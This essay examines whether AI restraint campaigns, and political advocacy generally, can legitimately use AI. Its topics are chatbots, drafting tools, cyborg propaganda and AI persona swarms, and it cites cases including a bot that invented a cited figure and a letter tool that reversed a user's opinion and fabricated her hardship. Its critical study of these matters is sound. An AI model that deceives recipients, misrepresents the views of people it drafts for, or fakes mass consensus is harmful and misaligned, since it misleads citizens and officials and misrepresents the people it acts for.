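# Legitimacy and backlash risks of AI-powered campaigns for AI restraint

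## Campaigns for AI restraint and the ways they can use AI

AI restraint means slowing, pausing, capping or strictly regulating the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few restraint advocates, the people and groups who campaign for it, have proposed that AI could help make their case, and some have built tools to do this. In an AI-powered campaign, AI writes, personalises, voices, illustrates or delivers a substantial part of the messages. Such a campaign might be unfair to the citizens and officials it addresses. It might also hurt its own cause, since people may distrust a warning about AI that an AI wrote. Few AI-powered campaigns for restraint are on record, so much of the evidence on both risks comes from campaigns about other issues.

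### Who campaigns for restraint

PauseAI organises protests and encourages volunteers to write to politicians. Its web tool, *Email Builder*, gives them a template letter for urging politicians to work towards a treaty on the computing power used to train AI, with a mechanism to pause dangerous training runs. About 500 people joined a march in London that PauseAI describes as the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI safety. PauseAI US relies on phone calls, and reports that constituents have made more than a thousand to their representatives, including 500 against federal preemption, which would have overridden state AI rules.

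ControlAI advertises to the public and sends cold emails to politicians, according to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). By Alfour's count, it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. Of these, 112 support its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence, which ControlAI defines as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

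The coalition extends beyond people who fear extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that voters feel present social and economic harms first but don't necessarily dismiss the larger danger. The coalition faces opponents of regulation, meaning the people, companies and groups that campaign against binding limits on AI. Some AI companies fund these opponents. In the United States, they can do so through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates.

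### Proposals to argue for restraint with AI

The movement's own writing suggests why campaigns might use AI to persuade people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) points out that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did, and concludes: "Judge work in AI governance by minds moved, not by clever papers." The paper argues for persuasion in general, not for persuasion by AI, but anyone who accepts its argument has a reason to want persuasion to be cheap.

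Mikhail Samin had been explaining extinction risk from AI to people he met, from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament, by listening to their questions, working out what information they lacked and supplying it. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, he wrote, "We've made a lot of progress automating this," and introduced a chatbot that answers objections to the claim that AI could kill everyone. The bot asks users for their age and profession. Samin says this is to tailor the answer to the person and to learn which arguments work on which narrow audience, with a possible Super Bowl commercial in mind.

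Samin's evidence that the bot works is thin. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025), another version of the post, reports 24 user ratings with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 10 means "completely changed my mind". The raters were self-selected, and at least one of those who gave a zero had already agreed with the bot.

On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a reader asked whether the same method could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines. Samin replied that the method depends on being right, because the actual arguments decide most conversations. Yet he keeps the prompt closed because he fears someone could alter it to argue for anything. These answers are in tension but may still be compatible, since, as a commenter on the other version observed, a tool that argues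 honestly can be easy to convert into one that does not.

Another user found that the bot had cited a figure of 69 per cent and a passage that were not in the paper it named, and called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the site carries a warning about invented links, and that the bot had stated clearly in the same conversation that most researchers do not assign a high probability to extinction. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of intentional deception, but it does not help a reader who repeats the invented figure.

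*Using AI to streamline your political advocacy*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more modest proposal for writing to representatives. It describes dictating unfiltered thoughts on AI governance into a phone for about eight minutes. The sender then adds the representatives' published positions and has Claude, Anthropic's assistant, draft ten short emails, each on a different aspect of the sender's view. Half an hour of work produces months of correspondence. The post answers the worry that this is inauthentic by pointing out that the sender reviews every text: "The AI isn't replacing your voice—it's helping you express it more efficiently." It also recommends a series over a single email because steady contact marks out a voter who cares deeply. This argument is weaker, because the method removes most of the effort that made steady contact a sign of caring.

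Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), written before the release of GPT-4, quotes the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dismissing the most ambitious version, "setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to provide scientifically literate arguments". Yudkowsky thought it would be "cool" but would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) lists "auto-generating mass media campaigns to shut down competitor companies by legal means" as a form of sabotage, and predicts that an institution with such plans would alienate its neighbours and attract staff who distrust outsiders. Critch would rather have developers show surprising capabilities to influential people who had doubted them, and let those people help with regulation. His warning is about an AI developer that uses a very powerful system against its rivals, so it applies only in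 part to a volunteer group with a chatbot, which has no such power for others to fear.

AI can also support public debate without arguing for a side. Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* proposes systems that forecast, check facts and assess how truthful other AI systems are. An advocate of AI restraint could support such tools and still reject Samin's bot.

### Seven uses of AI in a campaign

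The uses below run roughly from those that replace and conceal least to those that replace and conceal most.

1. Research and translation. AI finds sources, or carries a human text into another language. The code of PauseAI's website, for instance, can call on language models to adapt its content for readers in different countries.
2. Drafting for a named author. One person asks for a text, checks it and signs it. The British blog behind Tax Research UK's *Why write to your MP* (2025) offered readers a ChatGPT prompt for this purpose, and a comment there defends ChatGPT as a writing tool on a par with a dictionary or a spell checker.
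3. Personalised letters for supporters. An organisation supplies the tool and many people send the results. In Resistbot's *Introducing the AI Writer* (2023), an American service for contacting officials told users to send a news article or a bill number, plus a sentence or two on their position, and let the bot write the letter.
4. Openly labelled chatbots. The user knows that a machine is arguing, and no campaigner takes part in the exchange. Samin's bot is the example from the restraint movement.
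5. Synthetic images and voices. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. During the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) announced, that journalism group aimed AI-generated advertisements at the delegates, accusing the British prime minister of letting technology platforms set the agenda.
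6. Invented persons. The message comes from someone who does not exist, like the journalist "Michael Chen" of the news site Acutus, whose email to the movement features in PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.
7. Autonomous accounts. AI decides what to post and whom to answer, and nobody approves each message. Yudkowsky's GPT-4 on Twitter would have been one.

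The third use becomes more troubling if it turns into cyborg propaganda, in which real people send AI-written messages from their own accounts on a central organiser's instructions.

The order is rough because replacing people with AI is different from concealing that replacement. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. They sort AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and by whether the depiction promotes or attacks. Indian creators often made AI's role obvious, through labels or a cartoonish look, to lower their legal and reputational risks. A synthetic image may therefore conceal less about AI's role than an AI-written letter to an MP that looks ordinary.

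Daepp and colleagues also found that the main danger lies in efficiency rather than realistic fakes. AI let campaigners reach more languages, produce more formats, and vary a text so that copies look like independent opinions. Translation seems the most innocent use on the list, but it helps increase the scale of the troubling ones. They interviewed creators only in India, a country with heavy online propaganda, and restraint groups elsewhere face different laws. The reputational motive probably applies more strongly to restraint groups, since they campaign about AI.

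### What restraint groups do with AI, and their own rules

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* allows members to use AI for research and for developing ideas, but tells them not to publish AI-generated content, especially images or videos, as the group's own. It warns that "we can easily be labeled as hypocrites if we clearly use AI-generated content", and adds that the group is not anti-AI as such.

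PauseAI has also built an AI email writer. Its page, *Write Email Content*, describes a beta version at an address that the group does not advertise. The user researches a recipient and fills in some of about thirty fields. The assistant fills in the rest and drafts the email, with a warning to check for mistakes. Notes in PauseAI's website code describe the tool as help for volunteers who write outreach messages. Whether this breaks the rule depends on how one reads "our own". A volunteer who signs a letter to a politician is not publishing in PauseAI's name, so the email may not break the rule as worded. But the rule exists only to avoid charges of hypocrisy, which would apply to the email just as they would to a poster. It is unclear how many volunteers have used the writer, or whether it ever left beta.

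ControlAI's documented use of AI is smaller still. In June 2024, a staff member used free software to clone a Sky News reporter's voice from about fifteen seconds of speech, with her consent, to show how easily anyone could do it. In *Warning to UK politicians over risk of audio deepfakes*, Cohen (2024) describes hearing herself speak words that she had only written. ControlAI was then campaigning for a ban on deepfakes. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* defines them as AI-generated voices, images or videos that people have not consented to and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. Because the reporter had consented, the ban would not have covered the demonstration.

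Other tools look like AI but may not use it. ControlAI's *Write to your MP* generates an email from a postcode, while its *Write to your representative* gives supporters in other countries a fixed letter to copy. The Center for AI Safety says its *Reach Your Officials About AI* will draft and send a personalised message on the topics a supporter selects. Software could do all of this with stored paragraphs and no language model, and the tools' descriptions don't make clear whether they use one. The public record thus contains one movement chatbot, one experimental email writer, some automatic translation and one voice clone made with consent. It contains no evidence that a restraint group runs invented personas or autonomous accounts.

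Groups outside the movement have set different rules. WeMove Europe's *AI Policy at We Move Europe* permits stylised AI illustrations that nobody could mistake for photographs, requires a clear label on any AI-generated image, and lists deceptive content among its restricted or banned uses. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against irresponsible uses of digital technology, says in its guidelines that generative AI can aid that mission if used responsibly. Both groups focus on honest and careful use, whereas PauseAI's stricter rule is based on how the public would see a group that uses AI images to call for a pause.

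### Astroturfing, disclosure and two kinds of legitimacy

Astroturfing, which is older than AI, means presenting an organised or paid campaign as the spontaneous action of ordinary citizens. A supporter who sends an AI-drafted letter under her own name is not astroturfing if she holds the view it expresses, but an organiser who presents ten thousand such letters as spontaneous is astroturfing.

The usual remedy is to tell the audience that a campaign used AI, who paid for the message, or who directed it. A campaign can reveal one of these facts while hiding the others. For example, a video may carry an AI label but leave out its funder, and a letter may name a real constituent without mentioning that an advocacy group chose the subject and supplied the arguments.

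A campaign has normative legitimacy if its way of seeking influence is fair to fellow citizens, and perceived legitimacy if people judge it acceptable. Suppose a restraint group gives a thousand members an AI tool for writing to their MPs. Every member believes what the letter says, checks it, and adds a line saying that AI drafted it using the group's tool, but the MPs' staff delete the letters as machine spam. If help with writing is fair, this campaign is normatively legitimate but the staff don't see it that way. Now suppose the group invents the thousand constituents and doesn't disclose the tool, and the staff log the letters as local opinion. The staff accept this campaign even though it is unfair, and they would stop accepting it if they checked the addresses and discovered the deception.

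The AI penalty is how much lower people rate outreach, or its sponsor, when AI rather than a human conducts it. The honest group in the example may suffer it despite doing nothing wrong. Backlash is a broader term for a loss of trust, support or access that a campaign suffers because of its own methods, whether they were unfair or merely unpopular.

### Three positions and four questions

Critics of AI-scaled advocacy argue that it undermines democratic consent because a few organisers can create the appearance of mass support. Defenders of open assistance argue that AI widens participation when people use it to express views they really have, since many citizens lack the time, language skills or confidence to write unaided. Others argue that if advanced AI could kill everyone, advocates are justified in using AI persuasion to prevent that, even if doing so somewhat weakens the ordinary norms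 of campaigning.

They disagree on four questions. What can officials learn about the public from machine-written messages? Is disclosure enough to make AI-assisted advocacy acceptable, and which of the three facts must it cover? Who gains when opponents of regulation have the same tools? Do advocates who use AI discredit their own call to restrain it?

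## The case that AI-scaled advocacy undermines democratic consent

Critics of AI-scaled advocacy can accept that advanced AI is dangerous, that a pause would be wise, and even that most voters would welcome one. But because they care about how a democracy reaches a decision as well as what it decides, they still hold that campaigners would wrong their fellow citizens by winning the pause through public pressure that software produced.

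This view draws on deliberative democracy, a theory that laws get their authority from public discussion among citizens as well as from votes. The philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989) wrote what may be the theory's most-cited formula in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, where he held that an outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be "the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals" (quoted in *Democratic legitimacy and deliberative theory*).

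The word "could" lets a campaigner argue that a pause could win such an agreement, so the fake letters that secured the pause do no harm. But Cohen also wrote, in a passage quoted in Fabienne Peter's *Deliberative democracy*, that justification "proceeds through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens", which suggests that the argument has to take place. *Democratic legitimacy and deliberative theory* also quotes the political theorist Bernard Manin, who located legitimacy in the process by which people form their will, rather than in a will they already had. If Manin is right, real majority support for a pause does not excuse faking supporters. Cristina Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, describes a similar ideal of self-rule, in which laws must be made by the people as well as be good for them.

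Elected representatives need to know what voters want, so it is wrong to deceive them about it. This holds even for someone who thinks that elections alone confer authority, and who will find the rest of this argument too demanding.

### Four objections

AI can create a false impression of how many people care about an issue. When an MP receives four hundred letters about AI, the number is evidence that four hundred people cared enough to write. If one organiser's software produced them all, the number is misleading even when every argument in the letters is sound. The people whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan similarly regarded deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common a view appears to be.

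Jürgen Habermas described an older version of manufactured public opinion in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*. The public had stopped debating, but politicians could still invoke its supposed opinion to legitimate compromises it had no part in making. He wrote that the public sphere was "temporarily manufactured for show or manipulation". Faking public opinion may be wrong even if it fools no one in particular. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro discuss Cambridge Analytica's targeted advertising and the disinformation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, and argue that the moral concerns go beyond the effects on individuals. If an MP had already decided to vote for a pause, invented letters would not change her mind, but they would still enter the record as the voice of her constituency.

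A campaign can also hide who is speaking. Philosophers have long tested public conduct by asking whether a plan would still work if everyone knew about it. If it would work only in secret, it probably wrongs the people it affects, since they would resist it if they knew. For example, an organiser might send an MP a thousand differently worded letters so that she thinks a thousand people each decided to write. That plan fails if the organiser announces it. Giving members a drafting tool and telling the MP about it passes the test, because the plan doesn't depend on secrecy.

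This publicity test has limits. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need to hide their names to speak safely, and they can do so without pretending to be a crowd. A plan can also pass the test and still be unfair, because a sufficiently powerful person, such as a funder who can outspend everyone else, doesn't need secrecy.

Critics worry about the senders too, because AI lets citizens approve a text someone else supplied instead of reasoning for themselves. Habermas thought that people form a real public opinion only by consciously grappling with knowable facts in discussion with others who may correct them, and that otherwise their support is mere acclamation. A supporter who opens an app, sees a paragraph about limits on computing power and presses "send" may have neither grappled with the facts nor discussed them with anyone.

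The complaint that supporters' views are unoriginal is weak, because most people get their political arguments from somewhere else, and someone who reads an argument and finds it convincing has reasoned about it. A stronger complaint is that the MP may not really be having a discussion with a constituent. If she writes back to ask whether the limit should cover existing models, for example, the supporter may have to return to the app for an answer.

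Finally, AI may let influence depend on resources rather than on how many people hold a view. Peter argues that legitimacy in a deliberative democracy requires access to the institutions of public deliberation as well as one person, one vote. Thomas Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, finds that some people have the means to use algorithmic political communication and the sophistication to resist it, while others are vulnerable to it. A passage in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) argues that gross inequalities of power undermine confidence that shared reasoning will prevail. Its example is a firm that can move its investments elsewhere at almost no cost, and so has little reason to accept the result of a debate about labour standards.

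The objection about resources applies even to transparent campaigns. A restraint group with a generous donor and a clearly labelled chatbot would still be using money to be heard over unorganised citizens. How far AI changes this depends on who can get and use the tools, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that access is unequal.

### How cyborg propaganda works

All four objections apply to cyborg propaganda, which *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) defines and analyses. The practice combines the real accounts of a grassroots campaign with the automated text of a botnet, and works in four steps.

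1. **Central directive.** An organiser chooses a line, such as "Oppose the new tax bill", and enters it in a command app. AI monitors social media for new narratives and shifts in mood to inform that choice. An "autopilot" mode can even let AI identify divisive issues and draft the directive with little human involvement.
2. **AI variation.** A language model combines the directive with a profile of each participant, including their past posts, syntax and background. It produces thousands of versions, from academic-sounding arguments to casual complaints, each meant to resemble the participant's own voice.
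3. **Human sender.** Participants get a notification, approve their version with a couple of taps and post it from their own accounts. The organiser may use games or payments to keep them active.
4. **Feedback.** Software tracks how people react to the posts. The organiser adjusts the next directive accordingly, and the system uses the most successful posts to tune the model.

The variation in the second step deceives both the participant's friends, who recognise her usual voice and take the opinion for her own, and platforms, which look for suspiciously similar texts and find none. Earlier astroturfers needed templates to run a large campaign, and the templates made it easy to detect, but a language model removes most of this trade-off between scale and stealth.

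Human senders are still scarce, however. Kunst and colleagues point out that this gives organisers a reason to have participants report the political leanings of friends, family and neighbours, which the organisers can match to voter registers. Such a campaign may therefore intrude on people who never agreed to take part.

There is better evidence that such systems exist than that they work. Greenfly, a commercial platform, advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates". LogiVote generates a different AI-written comment for each user to post. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting that confirmed LogiVote has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They treat the marketing material as evidence of what companies claim, not of what campaigns have done. They also say their case for regulation does not depend on proof that any campaign changed minds.

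None of the examples that Kunst and colleagues give is a campaign for AI restraint. PauseAI's experimental email writer resembles the second and third steps of the system they describe, since AI drafts a message and a real person sends it. But the volunteer starts the process and chooses the recipient, and PauseAI doesn't mention central notifications or tracking of results in its description of the tool. If PauseAI added those two features and hid its own role, the tool would come close to that system.

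### Cognitive proxies and hidden directors

Kunst and colleagues give arguments for and against this practice. The argument against it is that participants "retain consent but surrender articulation", meaning they agree to the post, but someone else decides what it says and when it appears. The participants might be partisans who care more about the cause succeeding than about having their own voice, or people with little interest in politics who want the rewards. Either way, the argument goes, each becomes a "cognitive proxy", a human relay that gets a message past the filters.

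AI-written posts differ in how well they reflect the views of the people who post them. A PauseAI member who has worried about extinction for years can defend a post that software worded for her. A stranger who was paid to post the same text has in effect rented out her name, and may not even remember the post. Participants can also edit the text they receive, which is one reason for the reply that these systems give a voice to people who struggle to express views they already hold.

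Kunst and colleagues suggest that the main wrong may be deception about the source, rather than the lack of authorship. The audience believes it is hearing many independent citizens when it is hearing one hidden organiser many times over. AI help with drafting is becoming so widespread that it is hard to condemn a political post for that alone.

These two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the problem is the hidden organiser, a restraint group can fix it by revealing its role, though a label that mentions only AI would not be enough. Its members can go on using AI to write. If the problem is that participants give up their own reasoning, revealing the organiser changes nothing, and the group would have to get its members to think and write more for themselves. The hidden-organiser diagnosis is more convincing because it explains why cyborg propaganda seems worse than a petition, even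 though people who sign a petition also approve words that someone else wrote.

### When the senders are artificial too

A swarm of AI personas needs no human senders. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. Under this definition, the agents also adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. A bot that repeats one slogan on a schedule has few of these abilities.

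They are most concerned about synthetic consensus. A swarm could introduce the same idea into many unconnected communities, in the style of each, and "like" its own posts. People would then see apparent agreement across political divides. Since people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence, some would adopt the view and repeat it, which would make the false consensus partly real. Feofanov's *The Synthetic Public* (2026) is named for a public that technology simulates in this way, and treats simulation and deliberation as opposing political tendencies.

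Schroeder and colleagues also argue that swarms would damage collective judgment. A crowd can outperform experts when its members judge independently, because their errors tend to cancel out. This advantage shrinks quickly when errors are correlated. Suppose *n* equally reliable people estimate the same thing, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. It is a standard statistical result that their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With ten thousand people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten people. If one script is behind all ten thousand accounts, the correlation is close to 1 and the average is about as accurate as one person's estimate. Real crowds were never fully independent, since people read the same news and talk to one another, so a swarm would worsen an existing weakness.

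The warning is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional and acknowledge that Russia's influence operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. They think AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators, but they don't show a swarm doing so. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still called swarms "a plausible near-future escalation". The papers on swarms and cyborg propaganda are also not independent of each other, since Schroeder, Kunst and several of their colleagues worked on both.

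Some philosophers are less hostile to artificial personas. In *The Ethics of Political Bots*, Jonas Haeg makes a limited case for letting private individuals use them to influence political opinion.

### Why restraint advocates are especially exposed

Many restraint advocates complain that a few companies are making a decision for everyone without anyone's consent. This complaint has force only if consent matters regardless of results, since the companies can say they expect good results too. An advocate who fabricates public demand for a pause treats consent as something she can bypass for a good enough cause, which is what she accuses the companies of doing.

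She might answer that people must consent to being exposed to a danger, but not to being protected from it. A town doesn't need a vote to stop someone from storing explosives in a garage. But a pause would be a binding law with serious downsides. People could lose their jobs or wait longer for products or medical treatments they want, and they have a claim to be heard before that happens. Advocates also often say the public is on their side, and invented supporters would make that claim harder to check, even if it were true.

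The charge of inconsistency does not apply to advocates who argue only from the probability of extinction and never appeal to consent. If they fabricate support, they still have to answer the four objections, which don't depend on what they have said before.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning AI swarms couldn't simply counter malicious ones. Social media often rewards outrage and fear over nuance, and people with good aims are bound by ethical limits on deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation, the tactics that make malicious swarms effective. A group campaigning for AI restraint would give up much of a swarm's advantage if it respected those limits, and its complaint about consent would be hard to take seriously if it didn't. Schroeder and colleagues do accept that AI tools might broaden civic engagement if people clearly disclose their use and impersonate no one.

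### What AI adds to older campaign practices

Campaigners used prewritten messages and paid for attention long before language models existed. The table compares cyborg propaganda with four older practices in their usual forms.

| Practice | Does it falsify numbers? | Does it hide the speaker? | Does it replace reasoning? | Does influence follow resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form letters | Rarely, since identical texts are easy to recognise | Seldom, though the organiser may go unnamed | Largely, since senders approve a fixed text | Somewhat |
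| Phone banks | No, since every call takes a person's time | Not if callers name their campaign | Partly, since callers may follow a script | Somewhat |
| Speechwriters | No, since there is one speaker | Only the writer | Partly, but the speaker answers for the words | Somewhat |
| Paid advertising | Not if it is recognisable as advertising | Sometimes the funder | No, since nobody sends it as a personal view | Strongly |
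| Cyborg propaganda | Yes | Yes, it hides the organiser | Largely | Yes, if the tools or the senders cost money |

The objection to supplied texts is old. If it is wrong to send words that one didn't write, form letters are wrong too, and so are most political speeches. People accept speechwriters because they know that politicians employ them and because the politician must defend the speech afterwards. AI makes supplied texts cheaper and more common. It also imitates the sender's voice, which a form letter does not, so even her friends may think she wrote the text. This imitation increases the deception more than it reduces her own reasoning.

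Unequal resources were a problem before AI, too. Paid advertising already lets richer campaigns buy more influence, and its ethics remain in dispute. In *An Ethics of Campaign Advertising*, Attila Mráz derives a prohibition on targeted online advertising from his account of campaign ethics. AI may enlarge the existing inequality by giving rich campaigns more to buy, or reduce it by making good writing cheap.

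Hidden organisers also predated AI. DeSmog's *Astroturf attack on democracy is intentional* (2009), an angry article on a campaigning website, describes public relations firms that disguised corporate clients as constituents. According to the article, the firms won an exemption from new American lobbying disclosure rules in 1995, after conservative groups argued that forcing astroturf organisations to disclose their funding would attack free speech. The article also mentions a "Cost Per Activist" strategy. AI could bring that cost close to zero for invented activists and reduce it for real ones, whom a campaign must still recruit.

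The largest change is that differently worded letters no longer show that different people thought about the matter. Older campaigns could also fake their numbers. Kunst and colleagues mention China's "50 cent party", whose members paraphrased a central message. But someone had to write each paraphrase, so ten thousand differently worded letters were fairly good evidence that many people had put in some effort, though not that they had all acted independently. A language model can produce the same variety in minutes. This also hurts honest citizens, because a constituent who spends an evening writing her own letter can no longer prove her effort through its wording.

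Phone calls from real volunteers avoid this problem for now, and so do form letters. Advocacy tools personalise messages to make each one look like an individual effort, which also hides the coordination behind them. ControlAI's fixed letter for supporters outside Britain is cruder, but if three hundred people send it unchanged, their representatives can see that three hundred people have joined a campaign.

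## The case that open AI assistance widens participation

ControlAI's fixed letter lets a representative count supporters honestly, but it doesn't explain why any of them cares. A night-shift nurse who worries about AI in her hospital may have something to tell her MP that isn't in any template. If she lacks the time or the fluent English to write, the MP hears only from people who write easily. Defenders of AI assistance therefore compare an AI-drafted letter with what people like her would otherwise have sent, which is often nothing.

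The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders point out in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) that rich and powerful people have long hired writers to turn their ideas into persuasive prose. They think it is good that AI now gives more people the same help. They see a parallel in science, where researchers whose first language isn't English used to pay for writing help that AI now offers to everyone. They would also let a job seeker use AI to polish a cover letter, but not to invent experience.

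Some call political uses of AI "power-equalizing" when they help a citizen tell her legislator about her own life, and "power-concentrating" when they help corporate interests misrepresent the public, for instance through astroturfing. The first kind of use is a partial answer to critics who worry that supporters stop reasoning for themselves, since someone can think hard about an issue and still write badly.

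Schneier and Sanders admit that AI may add claims about history, law or policy that the sender can't reasonably check. This is a serious problem for letters about AI restraint, because a nurse who sends one is an authority on her ward but not on training runs or treaty verification. AI help is safer when it helps her express what she knows than when it supplies the technical case, which a restraint group may most want to include.

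It is also unclear whether AI help reaches people who were silent before or mostly leads those who already write to write more. The method of drafting ten emails at once, for example, came from someone who already had eight minutes' worth of things to say about AI governance. If most users are like that, AI will make the mail less representative.

### Unionizing influence

Kunst and colleagues warn against cyborg propaganda but also set out the case for it, which they call "unionizing influence". They imagine local activists who oppose a company's plans but post separately and are drowned out by paid advertising and influencers. If the activists coordinate their posts, they pool their influence as workers in a union pool their bargaining power. On this view, a participant who posts text drafted by software is giving up some individual expression for a better chance of changing something,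 not being duped, and if she edits the draft, she is its co-author.

Supporters of a pause could say the same. They are scattered, and some of the companies they want to restrain pay for professional lobbying.

Kunst and colleagues add that such systems could help dissidents under authoritarian governments. AI could word criticism to get past censors, and thousands of people could post at once, so that nobody has to risk going first. This is a good reason not to ban coordinated AI messages everywhere, but it does little to justify their use by a restraint campaign in a democracy, where people can safely write to their MP about AI.

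The union analogy justifies open coordination that the members control, not a hidden organiser. Employers know when they are bargaining with a union, and its members can usually elect its officers and vote on strikes. The union also doesn't present its demands as coming from employees who each acted independently. Kunst and colleagues likewise think that the benefit depends on who governs the system. If an organiser issues orders from the top, the system amplifies only the organiser, and wealthy interests could run such systems on a scale that no grassroots group could match.

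### The four conditions

Kunst and colleagues argue that the case for empowerment is credible only if four conditions hold at the same time.

1. **Contestability.** Scattered groups with little money can use the infrastructure on materially the same terms as rich ones.
2. **Directive transparency.** Before participants approve a text, they can inspect who is behind the central instruction, who funds it and what it is for.
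3. **Meaningful modifiability.** Participants can change the text substantially, so that they are co-authors and not relays.
4. **Organizational accountability.** Outsiders can identify the operator, who has the same disclosure duties as other political actors spending similar sums.

They judge that commercial tools systematically fail all four. Cheap text generation favours whoever builds a system first, and games and payments for participants favour organisations with money. The systems hide where instructions come from and optimise drafts for quick approval instead of careful editing.

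Kunst and colleagues base this verdict on the design of the systems, not on tests with users. The verdict is most convincing on transparency, because much of these systems' value to a campaign comes from hiding the coordination. It is less certain on modifiability, because they don't measure how many participants edit their texts before posting.

They accept that a decentralised and transparent tool would meet the conditions if its participants governed it. A nonprofit could build one, since it does not need to sell influence to clients. But nonprofit status alone guarantees little, because a nonprofit can hide its donors too.

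### Neighbors for Strong Communities

In July 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta led a coalition that sued to stop Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to his office's *That’s Not All Folks* (2026). The next month, a nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, urging them to write to Bonta in support of the merger. It warned that his lawsuit could cost the state thousands of jobs, because Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, had reportedly threatened to move the studio elsewhere. The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026) reports that the group had existed only since June and that several of its directors had worked as political consultants.

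In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (2026), Rachel Antell describes trying the group's letter tool on 20 August. Antell, an archival producer for documentaries, opposed the merger. The site suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. Instead, she typed fourteen words thanking Bonta for working to block the merger and save media jobs.

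Moments later, a draft appeared in her email account, ready to send, with her name and ZIP code at the bottom. It mentioned a time when finding steady work "felt impossible", an experience she had never described, and ended by urging Bonta to drop his opposition.

Tanner Kelly, the group's co-founder and spokesman, also founded Influent, the company whose software produced the letters. His defence of the campaign resembles the empowerment argument. "Anyone should be able to tell their story," he says in Yve Style's *AI Tactic Stuns as Pro-Paramount Pressures Rob Bonta on Antitrust*, and he calls the letters "AI-assisted" rather than AI-generated. He denied to The Intercept that he was running an astroturf campaign and pointed to the hundreds of real people taking part.

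After Antell's article appeared, Kelly wrote to her. In a follow-up, Antell quotes him as admitting that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened". He said the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system from inventing or inferring personal details about participants. He also objected that she had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and given a contrary answer to see how the system would react. When Antell checked the site again, the survey had closed. She asked the group to audit its earlier letters and tell participants to check theirs, but found no such notice on its website.

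Kelly's objection has some merit. Few sincere opponents of the merger would use the tool, so one deliberate test can't show how many letters misrepresented their senders, and Antell acknowledges that a coding error may have been the cause. Still, giving a system an awkward answer on purpose is a normal way to find faults. The software could also invent a memory for a supporter of the merger, who might leave it in because it made the letter more moving. The new safeguard, as Antell quotes it, covers invented details but not reversed conclusions.

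The tool probably fails the contestability condition. That condition concerns who can run such a campaign, so it isn't met just because anyone who received the text message could fill in the form. According to Yve Style, Kelly designed his approach to build grassroots movements for Fortune 100 companies. The merger's opponents, by Antell's account, relied on rallies and an open letter with more than 5,600 signatures. Without Influent's prices, it is unclear whether a group like theirs could have afforded the same service.

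The tool fails on transparency. Its purpose was clear enough, but Kelly refused to name the donors and insisted that the campaign was independent of Paramount. Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the messages, and Paramount did not respond to The Intercept. Participants therefore couldn't tell whether they were helping their neighbours or a company with billions of dollars at stake.

Modifiability is harder to judge. The tool meets Kunst and colleagues' condition in the sense that Antell could have rewritten or deleted the draft. But the condition covers only what a user can do to a draft once she has it, and by then the software had already replaced Antell's opinion with the campaign's. Antell thinks the conclusion was set before she typed a word: "Such a system is not assisting the writer. It is assisting a client." Her case suggests that the condition should also require a draft to express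 what the user actually said.

The group does a little better on accountability. Its incorporation papers listed directors, and Kelly answered questions from the press. But its website named no founders, board or funders, and its address was a private mailbox in a UPS shop, so a participant would have had to investigate to learn who was behind the letter. The Intercept found that the group had filed no campaign finance disclosures with the California Secretary of State. Kelly said the campaign had nothing to do with Bonta's coming election.

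An earlier campaign by the same group may have been worse. It opposed an ordinance in Knoxville, Tennessee, that would have removed surveillance cameras. According to a resident Antell cites, people whose survey answers favoured the cameras had a message sent straight to the county commission under their names, while opponents and undecided people did not get that option. If this second-hand account is right, the participants had no chance to change the message.

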